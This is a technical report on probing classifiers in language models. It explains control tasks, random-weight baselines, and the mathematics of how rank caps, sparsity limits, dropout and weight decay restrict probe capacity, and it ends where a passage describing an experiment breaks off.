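# Restricting probe capacity through rank, sparsity, dropout and weight decay

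## What a probe measures and why its capacity matters

A probe is a small supervised model trained on a neural network's internal activations to test whether they encode some property of the input, such as a word's part of speech or the sentiment of a sentence. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the method to 2015 studies of word vectors, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still counts probes among the most widely used tools for analysing neural networks.

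A probe is itself trained, so with enough flexibility and labelled examples, it can learn the property on its own, regardless of what the network has learned. Researchers therefore restrict their probes, and the restriction they choose affects both the accuracy they report and the conclusions they draw about the network.

### Representations, layers and probes

A neural network for text turns each word into a list of numbers and passes that list through a series of layers. Each layer recomputes the list and mixes in information from the surrounding words. The list a layer produces for a word is its representation of that word, a vector $h$ of $d$ numbers. Each position in the vector is a neuron, and the number there is its activation. Much of the early work on probing studied two networks from 2018, ELMo and BERT. ELMo is a language model that reads sentences in both directions with recurrent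 networks, which process one word at a time. BERT, from Google, is a transformer that learns by filling in hidden words, and in its smaller standard version $d$ is 768.

Part-of-speech tagging is the classic test case. Parts of speech are grammatical classes such as noun, verb and adverb, and the Penn Treebank, a hand-annotated collection of English text, divides them into 45 finer tags. Some words need context to tag, such as "love", which is a noun in "love is blind" and a verb in "they love music", but most do not. A program that gives every known word its most frequent tag, and calls every unknown word a noun, gets about 90 percent of tags right, against roughly 97 percent for a good tagger. Because the word alone is nearly enough to solve the task, the results of a tagging probe are harder to interpret.

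To probe a layer for parts of speech, a researcher runs the network over annotated sentences, stores $h$ for every word and leaves the network's own weights frozen. The researcher then trains the probe to predict each tag from $h$ and measures its accuracy on other sentences. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, compare three families of probe. A linear probe computes

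$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}(Ah + b).$$

Each row of the matrix $A$ gives one tag's score as a weighted sum of the activations, $b$ adds a constant, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. An MLP probe (a multilayer perceptron) inserts at least one hidden layer:

$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}(W_2\, g(W_1 h)),$$

where $g$ replaces negative numbers with zero and the formula leaves out the constants. This nonlinear step lets the probe respond to combinations of features that no single weighted sum can capture. A bilinear probe suits tasks about pairs of words, such as dependency edge prediction, where the probe must find the word on which each word grammatically depends. In "dogs chase cats", both nouns depend on "chase". The probe scores word $j$ as the head of word $i$ by

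$$h_j^\top A h_i + b$$

and applies softmax over all positions $j$ in the sentence.

These families differ in capacity, the range of input-to-label mappings that a probe family can fit, including arbitrary ones. On 768-dimensional vectors with 45 tags, a linear probe has 34,560 weights, while an MLP probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units has 813,000. Weight counts are only a rough guide to capacity, and a more direct measure is how well a probe can fit meaningless labels.

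### Why high accuracy is ambiguous

A probe might tag 97 percent of words correctly because the network's activations are organized by part of speech. It might also do so by identifying each word from the activations and applying tags it learned from the annotated examples. More generally, Hewitt and Liang argue that a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task from a representation that preserves its input.

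If no two inputs share a representation, some function maps each representation back to its input. Composing that function with the rule that assigns labels to inputs gives a function from representations to labels. An MLP with one hidden layer and enough hidden units can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region. This argument doesn't depend on what the probed network has learned about grammar.

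Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, turn the argument into a theorem. They measure what a representation $R$ reveals about a tag $T$ by mutual information, $I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$, which is the drop in uncertainty about the tag once the representation is known. Processing data can never add information, so BERT's vectors cannot reveal more about the tag than the sentence $S$ does:

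$$I(T;S) \geq I(T;\mathrm{BERT}(S)).$$

If BERT also gives every word in every sentence a distinct vector, one can invert the mapping and recover the sentence. Applying the same rule to the inverse gives the opposite inequality, so BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about parts of speech as the raw sentence does.

Contrary to common practice, Pimentel and colleagues conclude that anyone who wants to estimate this information should use the most accurate probe available, however complex, because a weak probe underestimates it. They concede that many researchers instead want to know how easy the property is to extract, and they call for a rigorous definition of ease of extraction.

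Their theorem assumes that the vectors are distinct. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove a corresponding result for decoder-only transformers, the design behind GPT-style models. Under standard random initialisation and any finite amount of gradient training, different prompts produce different final-word representations with probability one. They also compared the representations of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two that coincided.

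The proof also covers untrained networks, so a network preserves its input even before training. When a probe fails, the information is almost certainly still present, but a simple probe may be unable to extract it. In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair of prompts lay only 0.001 apart. Nikolaou and colleagues recover the exact text with an algorithm that proposes candidate words and reruns the network to check them, which is far more elaborate than a weighted sum. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) describes recovery from GPT-2 as having a single correct answer that is difficult to compute efficiently.

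A probe's accuracy therefore needs to be compared with a baseline. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to detect whether a model has already seen benchmark questions, treats this as the consensus of the field. It requires two controls: a task with randomised labels, and the strongest classifier that can be built from surface differences between the sets of questions. Even a well-controlled result doesn't show that the network uses the property. Belinkov stresses that the network and probe are trained separately, so a probe can find information that the network doesn't use in its predictions.

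### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang address this problem with a control task, which keeps the inputs and label set of the real task but assigns a random label to each word type, meaning each distinct word in the vocabulary. Every occurrence of "love" therefore has the same tag. For tagging, they draw the random labels in proportion to the real tag frequencies. For dependency edges, they randomly give each word type one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. Grammar doesn't predict these assignments, so a probe can succeed only by identifying the word and memorising its label. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

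An invented example shows what the subtraction adds. It has five word types, three nouns and two verbs, which are equally frequent and all present in the training data. Each word's representation has six numbers. The first is +1 for nouns and −1 for verbs. The other five identify the word, and each is 1 for its own word and 0 for the rest. One probe can read only the five identity numbers, so it works as a look-up table, and the other can read only the first number.

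| Word type | Real label | Control label | Look-up probe, control task | One-number probe, control task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| river | noun | noun | noun | noun |
| kettle | noun | verb | verb | noun (wrong) |
| idea | noun | noun | noun | noun |
| arrive | verb | noun | noun | verb (wrong) |
| devour | verb | verb | verb | verb |

Both probes score 100 percent on the real task. The look-up probe also scores 100 percent on the control task, so its selectivity is zero. The one-number probe must treat all nouns alike and all verbs alike, so it can score at most 60 percent with these control labels, and its selectivity is 40 points. With so few words, this result depends a good deal on which control labels are drawn. Averaged over all 32 possible labellings, the one-number probe's best control accuracy is 75 percent and its selectivity is 25 points. With a real vocabulary of thousands of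 words, this variation averages out.

Both probes in the example are linear, so linearity alone does not prevent memorising. It may still help in practice. Hewitt and Liang found that linear and MLP probes on ELMo's first layer had almost equal tagging accuracy, but the linear probe's selectivity was more than 20 points higher.

Pimentel and colleagues object to control tasks altogether. A control task removes the ambiguity that makes tagging depend on context, so the best possible solver is a look-up table that guesses the most frequent tag for unknown words. The table's error rate is the share of unknown words multiplied by the error rate of those guesses. If 3 percent of words are unknown and 85 percent of the guesses are wrong, the table scores about 97.5 percent without using context. Pimentel and colleagues also question penalising memorisation, since learning a language consists partly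 of memorising words. These objections are a good reason not to choose probes by selectivity alone. They are much weaker against using the control task as a warning, because a probe that fits arbitrary labels nearly as well as real ones could have reached its score on the real task by memorisation too.

Another problem is that control accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a prompt-based method that reached 74.48 percent on the tagging control task. By that measure it would have been the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Control accuracy fell substantially for all three methods when a random network replaced the trained one. Some representations make word identity easier to extract than others, so a selectivity score reflects both the probe and the representation.

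Belinkov adds that it is unclear how to extend the idea from single words to properties of whole sentences. Researchers nonetheless now use randomised controls well beyond grammar. For example, *What are They Thinking?* (2026) reports probes for concepts such as ambition in Llama, Gemma and Qwen models alongside probes trained on random labels or random embeddings.

### Networks with random weights

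In the other common baseline, researchers keep the original labels and train the same probe on a network with the same architecture but random, untrained weights. If the probe is just as accurate there, little of its accuracy on the original network comes from what that network learned.

Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, trained MLP probes on trained recurrent networks and on an untrained network of the same kind. With all the labelled data, about 50,000 sentences, the untrained network came within 3 percentage points of the best trained one on part-of-speech tagging. On supertagging, a finer task with 1,327 categories, it was 8 points behind. With 1 percent of the labelled data, the best trained network lost only 2 points on part-of-speech tagging, while the untrained one fell below every trained network and below a baseline that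 gives each word its most frequent tag.

Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probe was memorising configurations of neighbouring words. To test this, they trained probes to identify a neighbouring word from a single word's representation, and the probes were more accurate on the untrained network than on any of the trained ones. A network with random weights transforms a sentence but still preserves information about its words, which a probe can learn to use if it has enough training examples.

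*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the baseline into a statistical test. It compares linear probes on BERT with probes on 100 randomly reinitialised copies, and counts how often a random copy matches or beats the trained network. If $m$ of the 100 do so, the p-value is $(1+m)/101$, so the smallest possible value is just under 0.01. For sentiment, probes on every layer easily beat random guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on random networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers stayed above the baseline. The test found no clear contribution from training in the other layers, but they may still contain part-of-speech information, since much of it is already available in the initial word vectors.

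### Four restrictions and three aims

Researchers can limit a probe's capacity in advance instead of measuring it afterwards. A rank constraint caps how many independent directions of the representation the probe's weight matrix can use. A sparsity constraint allows a linear probe at most $k$ non-zero weights, so it reads at most $k$ neurons. Dropout sets a random subset of the probe's inputs or hidden units to zero at each training step. Weight decay penalizes the sum of the squared weights, which pushes the weights towards zero.

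Papers often justify these measures by saying that a probe should be "simple", a word that covers at least three different aims.

**Generalising to new data.** Machine learning ordinarily uses dropout and weight decay to narrow the gap between training and test accuracy. Hewitt and Liang point out that this is not enough for selectivity, as the five-word example shows. The look-up probe scores 100 percent both on its training sentences and on new sentences that contain the same words, so there is no gap to narrow. Only words absent from the training data would reveal that the probe relies on look-up, and ordinary test sets contain few of them.

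To prevent memorisation, a restriction has to lower accuracy on the control task more than on the real task. This is possible when the real labels follow a pattern across word types that the representation makes available, as the first number does in the example, while the probe has to store the control labels word by word. A restriction that lowers both accuracies equally does not change selectivity.

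Restricting a probe can also measure how compactly a property is encoded. The researcher tightens the restriction until accuracy drops, then reports how few directions or neurons the probe needed to stay accurate. In 2020, Elena Voita and Ivan Titov proposed a related measure, the length of the shortest code that transmits the labels to someone who already has the representations. This length increases with both the probe's complexity and its errors. Barez and colleagues describe this as a shift from asking whether a property can be extracted to asking how easily it can be extracted.

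The number of neurons a probe needs does not determine whether it memorises. A network might spread the distinction between nouns and verbs over 300 neurons, and a probe limited to ten would then do badly even though no memorisation was involved. Conversely, if a single neuron had a different value for each of the five words, a flexible enough probe could memorise every label, real or random, from that neuron alone.

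## How each restriction limits a probe: the mathematics

Rank caps and sparsity limits shrink the family of probes by excluding some weight matrices. Weight decay and dropout exclude none, but they add a penalty during training that changes which probe is selected. In classification, multiplying all of a probe's weights and constants by the same positive number leaves its highest-scoring label unchanged. A limit on the size of the weights therefore cannot by itself rule out any labelling, including a memorised one, and can only make some labellings harder to fit than others.

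### Rank

A linear probe for 45 tags on ELMo's 1,024-dimensional vectors has a weight matrix $A$ with 45 rows and 1,024 columns, or 46,080 weights. To cap its rank at $\ell$, Hewitt and Liang replace the matrix with a product of two smaller ones,

$$A = LR,$$

and train both. $R$ has $\ell$ rows and 1,024 columns. It compresses the representation to $\ell$ numbers, each a weighted sum of all the activations. $L$ has 45 rows and $\ell$ columns, and it computes the tag scores from those $\ell$ numbers. With $\ell = 10$, $R$ has 10,240 weights and $L$ has 450, which makes 10,690 in total, less than a quarter of the original number.

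Even this count is slightly too high, because inserting any invertible 10-by-10 matrix followed by its inverse between the factors leaves the product unchanged. This makes 100 of the numbers redundant. Recht, Fazel and Parrilo (2007), in *Guaranteed Minimum-Rank Solutions of Linear Matrix Equations via Nuclear Norm Minimization*, give the exact count for an $m$-by-$n$ matrix of rank $r$ as $r(m+n-r)$, which here is 10,590.

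Two words with the same ten compressed numbers get the same scores, however much their representations differ elsewhere. The cap therefore limits how the probe can arrange the words. It does not limit how many neurons the probe reads, since each of the ten sums can draw on all 1,024, or how many tags it can assign. With suitable constants, even a rank-one probe can assign all 45 tags if each tag's words occupy a separate stretch of a single line. Under a control task, the probe has to find ten weighted sums that group thousands of unrelated words by their random labels, and there is no reason to expect the network's representations to provide them.

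A rank cap has no effect once it reaches the number of outputs. Hewitt and Liang's default setting is rank 1,000, but their linear tagging probe can never exceed rank 45. A rank cap also has no effect on binary concept probes. A probe with a single output, such as a detector for positive sentiment, has a weight matrix with one row, so its rank is already one. A softmax probe with two classes has two rows, but only their difference affects the probabilities, so it also uses a single direction.

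A rank limit does have an effect when the compressed numbers feed a larger probe. The bilinear probe for dependency edges produces one score per pair of words, but its 1,024 × 1,024 matrix has over a million weights. At rank 50 it has 102,400, and it compares two words using 50 numbers from each. For MLP probes, Hewitt and Liang treat the number of hidden units as the counterpart of rank. An MLP with ten hidden units has the same 10,690 weights as the rank-10 linear probe and differs only in the nonlinear step between the two matrices. They note that one could also cap the rank of an MLP's matrices and keep the hidden layer wide. Such a probe would use few directions but could still compute complicated functions of them, so it might memorise a good deal from ten numbers.

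A researcher can also penalise rank instead of capping it. Every matrix stretches a set of perpendicular input directions by certain factors, called its singular values, and maps them to perpendicular output directions. The rank is the number of non-zero singular values, and the nuclear norm $\|A\|_*$ is their sum. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020), in *Pareto Probing*, train linear probes to minimise

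$$-\sum_i \log p(t_i \mid h_i) + \lambda \|A\|_*,$$

where $t_i$ is the correct tag of word $i$ and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The nuclear norm is convex, which means that its graph is bowl-shaped and has no false minima. As Recht and colleagues explain, it is the closest convex lower bound to the rank among matrices whose singular values are at most one. Minimising the rank itself is computationally intractable in general.

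Weight decay on $A$ penalises the sum of the squared singular values, which does not favour low rank as a nuclear-norm penalty does. For example, a matrix with singular values 1 and 0 and one with singular values of about 0.71 and 0.71 both have squares that sum to 1, so weight decay penalises them equally. Their nuclear norms are 1 and about 1.41, so a nuclear-norm penalty favours the rank-one matrix. If weight decay is instead applied to the factors $L$ and $R$, a standard result shows that the smallest possible value of half the sum of their squared entries is the nuclear norm of $LR$, provided that the factors are wide enough to represent the matrix. A factored probe with weight decay therefore also has a nuclear-norm penalty.

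*Pareto Probing* uses the penalty to measure how much accuracy a probe retains as it becomes simpler, not to improve generalisation. With few input features and large training sets, Pimentel and colleagues expect any such penalty on a linear probe to lower test accuracy.

### Sparsity

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, train $k$-sparse probes, those with at most $k$ non-zero weights, on language models, and turn every property with several values into separate yes-or-no questions. Once someone has chosen the neurons, training is easy, since the result is an ordinary linear probe with $k$ inputs. The difficulty lies in choosing among the

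$$\binom{d}{k}$$

possible subsets of $d$ neurons. A layer of 768 neurons has 294,528 pairs and about $2 \times 10^{22}$ sets of ten.

Ranking neurons one at a time can miss those that are useful only in combination. Suppose one neuron carries the target plus a large disturbance and another carries only the same disturbance. The second is useless alone, but subtracting it from the first recovers the target exactly.

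The search for the best $k$ neurons is NP-hard, which means that a fast general method for it would also solve a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. The usual proof uses a puzzle from this class. Given $3q$ items and a list of three-item sets, the puzzle is to decide whether some $q$ of the sets cover every item exactly once. Each item becomes a training example with target 1, and each set becomes a neuron with activation 1 on its three items and 0 elsewhere. The probe has no constant term. Any $q$ neurons are active on at most $3q$ examples between them, so they can fit the target perfectly only if their sets don't overlap and therefore solve the puzzle. A fast way to find the best $q$ neurons would then be a fast way to solve every such puzzle. For small $k$, Gurnee and colleagues can still find a provably best subset, and for larger $k$ they use faster approximate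 methods.

One common approximation is an L1 penalty, which adds the sum of the absolute weights to the loss. Recht and colleagues describe it as the counterpart of the nuclear norm. If no weight exceeds one in size, it is the closest convex lower bound to the number of non-zero weights. *Exploiting the structure effectively and efficiently in low rank matrix recovery* (2018) describes both geometrically. The weight vectors with an L1 norm of at most one form a solid whose corners are vectors with a single non-zero entry, and rank-one matrices correspond to these corners for the nuclear norm. Penalised solutions tend to lie on corners and edges, where some weights or singular values are exactly zero.

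An invented example shows how L1 differs from an exact limit on the number of neurons. A linear regression probe predicts a target with variance 1 from two uncorrelated neurons, and all three variables have mean zero. The loud neuron has variance 4 and covariance 1 with the target, while the quiet neuron has variance 0.01 and covariance 0.01 with the target. Without a penalty, each weight is the neuron's covariance with the target divided by its variance, which gives 0.25 for the loud neuron and 1.0 for the quiet one. Each neuron lowers the mean squared error by its squared covariance divided by its variance, which is 0.25 for the loud neuron and 0.01 for the quiet one. A probe limited to exactly one neuron therefore keeps the loud neuron at its unpenalized weight of 0.25.

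If the probe instead minimises half the mean squared error plus $\mu|w|$ for each weight, the solution is

$$w = \mathrm{sign}(\mathrm{cov})\,\frac{\max(|\mathrm{cov}| - \mu,\ 0)}{\mathrm{variance}}.$$

With $\mu = 0.1$, the quiet neuron's weight is exactly zero and the loud neuron's is 0.225. The penalty selects the same neuron but also shrinks its weight. This is one reason to use L1 only for selection and then retrain on the selected neurons, as Gurnee and colleagues do with every selection method they test.

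The two methods can also select different neurons, because the L1 penalty selects by covariance with the target, which depends on a neuron's scale. A third neuron with variance 0.0001 and covariance 0.009 would have a correlation of 0.9 with the target, making it by far the best single predictor, but the L1 penalty would set its weight to zero because its covariance is below the threshold of 0.1.

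### Weight decay

For a linear regression probe, weight decay is ridge regression. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, derive what it does to each direction of the representation. They first rotate the coordinates to the principal directions of the activations, along which the activations are uncorrelated. A rotation leaves the sum of squared weights unchanged, so the problem splits into a separate one for each direction. Let $z_j$ be the coordinate of example $j$ along one of these directions and $f_j$ its target, both with mean zero. The weight $w$ minimises

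$$\sum_{j=1}^{n}(w z_j - f_j)^2 + \lambda w^2.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $w\left(\sum_j z_j^2 + \lambda\right) = \sum_j z_j f_j$, and dividing by $n$ gives

$$w = \frac{\mathrm{cov}}{\mathrm{variance} + \lambda/n}.$$

The penalty adds the same amount to every denominator, so it shrinks a weight most when the variance is small. In the example, $\lambda/n = 0.1$ changes the loud weight from 0.25 to $1/4.1 \approx 0.244$ and the quiet weight from 1.0 to $0.01/0.11 \approx 0.091$. The loud direction keeps about 98 percent of its weight and the quiet one about 9 percent. Statisticians call the sum of these fractions the effective number of parameters, which here falls from 2 to about 1.07. By this measure, weight decay lowers capacity without removing any direction.

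Quiet directions deserve some suspicion because chance alone can give them large weights. With $n$ examples, a direction that has no real relation to the target still shows a covariance of about

$$\frac{\sigma_v\,\sigma_f}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $\sigma_v$ and $\sigma_f$ are the standard deviations of the direction and the target. Dividing by the variance $\sigma_v^2$ gives an unpenalised weight of about $\sigma_f/(\sigma_v\sqrt{n})$, which grows without limit as the direction becomes quieter. With 100 examples, chance would typically give the quiet direction in the example a covariance of 0.01 and a weight of 1.0, exactly the values it has. The loud direction's covariance of 1 is five times what chance would typically produce. Emneby and colleagues link such inflated weights to probes that predict well but barely affect the network's output when someone edits activations along their directions.

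As $\lambda$ grows very large, the weights become proportional to the covariances with the target, so the probe need not point along the direction with the most variance. A high-variance direction unrelated to the target gets a weight near zero at any penalty.

The same $\lambda$ can give penalties of different strengths in different papers, because some researchers sum the loss over examples and others average it. With a summed loss, the effective penalty is $\lambda/n$, so doubling the data halves it, whereas with an averaged loss it doesn't depend on $n$.

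### Dropout

Input dropout removes each activation with probability $p$ and usually divides the remaining ones by $1-p$ to keep the average the same. *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (Wager, Wang and Liang, 2013) shows that, for squared loss, one can replace this random process with a fixed penalty.

Take one example with activations $x_1, \dots, x_d$ and target $y$. After dropout, activation $j$ has mean $x_j$ and variance $\frac{p}{1-p}x_j^2$. The expected squared error is the squared error of the average prediction plus the variance of the prediction:

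$$\mathbb{E}\Big(y - \sum_j w_j \tilde{x}_j\Big)^2 = \Big(y - \sum_j w_j x_j\Big)^2 + \frac{p}{1-p}\sum_j w_j^2 x_j^2.$$

Averaged over examples with mean-zero activations, the last term becomes $\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_j w_j^2\sigma_j^2$, where $\sigma_j^2$ is the variance of neuron $j$. This is weight decay with a strength proportional to each neuron's variance. *The Flip Side of the Reweighted Coin* (2021) gives the factor $\frac{p}{1-p}$ as $\frac{1}{q}-1$, where $q$ is the probability of keeping a neuron. Only the mean and variance of the noise enter the calculation, so multiplying activations by Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance has the same effect.

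If the neurons are uncorrelated, the ridge formula applies with $\frac{p}{1-p}\sigma_j^2$ in place of $\lambda/n$:

$$w_j = \frac{\mathrm{cov}_j}{\sigma_j^2 + \frac{p}{1-p}\sigma_j^2} = (1-p)\,\frac{\mathrm{cov}_j}{\sigma_j^2}.$$

Dropout multiplies every weight by the same factor. At $p = 0.4$ the loud and quiet weights become 0.15 and 0.6, so their ratio is unchanged. Thresholding the output at its mean would give the same labels with or without dropout on both real and control tasks, so under these assumptions dropout could not change selectivity.

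*Asymptotics of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Dropout Regularization in Linear Models* (Li, Schmidt-Hieber and Wu, 2024) gives the general solution, which covers correlated neurons. Dropout doesn't change each neuron's variance, but it multiplies the covariances between neurons by the probability of keeping a neuron. Any change in the probe's direction therefore comes from correlations between neurons.

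To see how large the change can be, suppose the network spreads the loud and quiet signals over two neurons, one carrying their sum and the other their difference, each divided by $\sqrt{2}$. Both neurons now have variance 2.005, and they are almost copies of each other. Because their variances are equal, dropout at 0.4 acts exactly like weight decay with $\lambda/n = 0.667 \times 2.005 \approx 1.34$. The weight becomes 0.187 along the loud direction and 0.007 along the quiet direction. This calculation is original to this report, as are the last two rows of the table.

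| Restriction | Loud direction | Quiet direction | Quiet divided by loud |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 1.0 | 4 |
| Weight decay, λ/n = 0.1 | 0.244 | 0.091 | 0.37 |
| Dropout 0.4, one neuron per direction | 0.15 | 0.6 | 4 |
| Dropout 0.4, directions mixed over two neurons | 0.187 | 0.007 | 0.04 |
| L1 penalty, μ = 0.1, one neuron per direction | 0.225 | 0 | 0 |
| Exactly one neuron, one neuron per direction | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

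Whether dropout suppresses a quiet direction depends on how the network distributes that direction over neurons. Dropout has less effect on signals that many neurons share. If $m$ neurons carry identical copies of a signal, dropout at 0.4 keeps a fraction $m/(m+0.667)$ of the signal's total weight, which is 60 percent for one neuron and 94 percent for ten. Input dropout will therefore do little to stop a probe from using word identity if the network encodes it redundantly.

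These formulas assume that activations have mean zero. For raw activations, the mean square replaces the variance in the penalty, so a neuron with a large constant offset is penalized heavily even if it varies little.

### Logistic and MLP probes

Most probes predict categories and are trained with logistic or softmax loss, for which the formulas hold only approximately. Without a penalty, if a linear boundary separates the training examples perfectly, no finite weights minimize the loss, because doubling the weights makes every correct prediction more confident and lowers the loss. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained probes on an image classifier for 148 object concepts, each with 50 images containing the object and 50 without it. All 148 training sets were perfectly separable.

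In $d$ dimensions, a linear probe can fit any labelling of up to $d+1$ points in general position, including random labels. A rank cap does not lower this limit for a single-output probe. Restricting the probe to $k$ fixed neurons lowers the limit to $k+1$ such points, and choosing the neurons freely raises it in proportion to the logarithm of $d$.

When the weights diverge, only their direction is meaningful, and it depends on the training algorithm. Plain stochastic gradient descent tends towards the boundary with the widest margin between the classes, but Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that Adam, a popular alternative with adaptive step sizes, gave noticeably different solutions. So even without a penalty, training a probe on separable data favours some directions over others, in a way the probe's designer may not have chosen.

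Any positive amount of weight decay makes the solution finite and unique. Its effect on each direction resembles the ridge formula, but an example counts for less when the probe is already confident about it. With a strong penalty and balanced labels, every predicted probability stays near one half. If the penalty is $\frac{\lambda}{2}w^2$ and the labels are 0 and 1, a short original calculation then gives

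$$w \approx \frac{\mathrm{cov}}{\mathrm{variance}/4 + \lambda/n}.$$

Quiet directions again lose the most. With a weaker penalty, the directions no longer separate, and there is no closed formula. Emneby and colleagues present a theory that covers only regression probes, and they name a logistic version as a natural next step.

For dropout with logistic loss, Wager and colleagues approximate the penalty, summed over examples, as

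$$\frac{1}{2}\,\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_{i}\hat{y}_i(1-\hat{y}_i)\sum_j x_{ij}^2 w_j^2,$$

where $\hat{y}_i$ is the predicted probability for example $i$. A weight costs nothing on examples where its neuron is inactive, and little where the prediction is confident. A neuron that is rarely active but decisive when it is can therefore have a large weight at low cost. Wager and colleagues tested this on simulated data with 50 informative features, each active 4 percent of the time, and 1,000 uninformative ones that were always active. On test examples with an active informative feature, dropout reached 73 percent accuracy and weight decay 66 percent. Over all test examples, the figures were 55 and 53 percent.

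This preference is a problem for probing. In the five-word example, the look-up probe relied on numbers that were each active for a single word, and dropout penalises such features least. Real networks rarely devote one neuron to each word, so the problem is usually less severe in them.

The approximation also fails when predictions become very confident. *On the Inductive Bias of Dropout* (Helmbold and Long, 2014) analyses the exact penalty. If a probe uses only one feature, the penalty stays below $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ however large the weight becomes. If it uses two, the penalty usually grows without limit as both weights increase. Ordinary weight decay does not favour a single dominant feature in this way. The paper also proves that dropout gives a unique finite solution exactly when no single feature separates the labels on the examples where it is nonzero. A neuron that is active on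 just one training example fails this condition, so dropout would let its weight diverge, while weight decay would keep it finite.

The formulas apply less directly to MLP probes. With the rectifier from the first section as $g$, doubling all the weights into a hidden unit and halving those out of it leaves the probe's output unchanged. Training with weight decay settles on the balance that minimizes the penalty, where each unit contributes twice the product of its incoming and outgoing weight lengths. Because these products are not squared, their sum works like an L1 penalty on whole hidden units and can remove some of them entirely.

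Dropout on hidden units works differently. Mianjy and Arora (2019), in *On Dropout and Nuclear Norm Regularization*, study networks with squared loss and no nonlinear step. For one hidden layer, the dropout penalty sums the squared products over units, which encourages the network to spread its work evenly. Once it does so, the penalty equals the squared nuclear norm of the overall weight matrix, adjusted for the covariance of the inputs, times

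$$\nu = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1}{\text{number of hidden units}}.$$

Hidden dropout therefore pushes a probe with several outputs towards low rank, but only weakly when the layer is wide. At $p = 0.4$, $\nu$ is 0.067 with ten hidden units and 0.0007 with 1,000. With a single output, dropout only multiplies all the weights by $1/(1+\nu)$. This shrinks them by 6 percent with ten units and by less than 0.1 percent with 1,000.

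Chizat, Marion and Yesbay (2025), in *Phase Diagram of Dropout for Two-Layer Neural Networks in the Mean-Field Regime*, add a nonlinear step and let the hidden layer grow without limit. They find that dropout still acts as a penalty only if the learning rate, the size of each training step, shrinks at least as fast as the inverse of the width. They consider such steps impractically small. At larger learning rates, dropout only makes each hidden unit skip some updates at random. Their proof assumes squared loss and bounded hidden units, so it doesn't directly cover a tagging probe with 1,000 rectified units. But together with Mianjy and Arora's result, it gives good reason to doubt that dropout restricts a wide MLP probe much.

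### Which coordinate changes leave a restriction unchanged

A network's coordinates are partly arbitrary. For example, multiplying a neuron's activation by 20 and dividing the next layer's weights for it by 20 leaves the network's outputs unchanged. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, argue that a restriction should ideally be unaffected by such changes, since otherwise a property may look accessible in one coordinate system but not in another. They prove that, under certain conditions, two models with identical outputs have final-layer representations that differ only by an invertible linear map and a shift. They then classify the probe families that remain unchanged under all such maps.

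In the two-neuron example, multiplying the quiet neuron by 20 raises its variance to 4 and its covariance to 0.2. With $\lambda/n = 0.1$, its weight becomes $0.2/4.1 \approx 0.049$, which corresponds to 0.98 in the original units instead of 0.091. Weight decay almost removed the neuron before rescaling but now barely shrinks its weight, although the neuron carries the same information. Under dropout, its weight in the original units is 0.6 in both cases. *A Bayesian encourages dropout* (2014) identifies this insensitivity to scale as an advantage of the dropout penalty over the ordinary L2 penalty.

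Many researchers avoid the scale problem by dividing each neuron by its standard deviation before applying weight decay, which Wager and colleagues call standard practice. For squared loss and mean-zero activations, this makes weight decay equivalent to the dropout penalty, and the two give the same solution when $\lambda/n = p/(1-p)$. The probe then no longer depends on the scale of each neuron, but it still depends on how the network distributes a signal over neurons.

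Sparsity depends even more directly on the choice of neurons. Gurnee and colleagues therefore apply the sparsity restriction to activations just after a nonlinear step that acts on each neuron separately, because that step makes individual neurons more likely to be meaningful on their own. They see no such reason to expect sparse encodings in the residual stream, the running sum to which each transformer layer adds its output.

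If new coordinates are $h' = Mh$ for an invertible matrix $M$, the probe needs the weights $AM^{-1}$ to produce the same scores. These weights always have the same rank as $A$. They have the same sum of squares for every $A$ only if $M$ is a rotation or reflection, and the same number of non-zero entries for every $A$ only if $M$ just reorders or rescales neurons. Dropout gives the same result in both coordinate systems if zeroing a neuron has the same effect before and after the change of coordinates, which again allows only reordering and rescaling. Lee and Kondor prove the contrast between low rank and sparsity for polynomial probes. The other entries in the table are this report's own deductions from the definitions.

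| Restriction | Any invertible linear map | Rotation | Rescaling single neurons | Reordering neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank cap | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |
| Nuclear-norm penalty | changed | unchanged | changed | unchanged |
| Weight decay | changed | unchanged | changed | unchanged |
| Input dropout | changed | changed | unchanged | unchanged |
| At most $k$ neurons | changed | changed | unchanged | unchanged |
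| L1 penalty | changed | changed | changed | unchanged |

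## Sweeps of probe restrictions scored against control tasks

The formulas show only the direction of each restriction's effect on a probe. To measure how much memorisation each restriction prevents on a real network, Hewitt and Liang tightened one restriction at a time and trained each probe on both the real labels and the control labels.

### Hewitt and Liang's experiment

Hewitt and Liang trained their probes on 39,832 sentences from the Penn Treebank. They report accuracy on the held-out development set, which they also used to decide when to stop training. They took representations from the first of ELMo's two contextual layers, which earlier work had found the most useful across a range of tasks.

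For part-of-speech tagging, they compared a linear probe with MLPs with one hidden layer (MLP-1) or two (MLP-2). For dependency edges, they compared a bilinear probe with MLPs that take the concatenated vectors of two words and output one score for the pair. They evaluated each predicted edge separately and did not require the edges of a sentence to form a tree.

Each probe had a default setting, from which they changed one restriction at a time:

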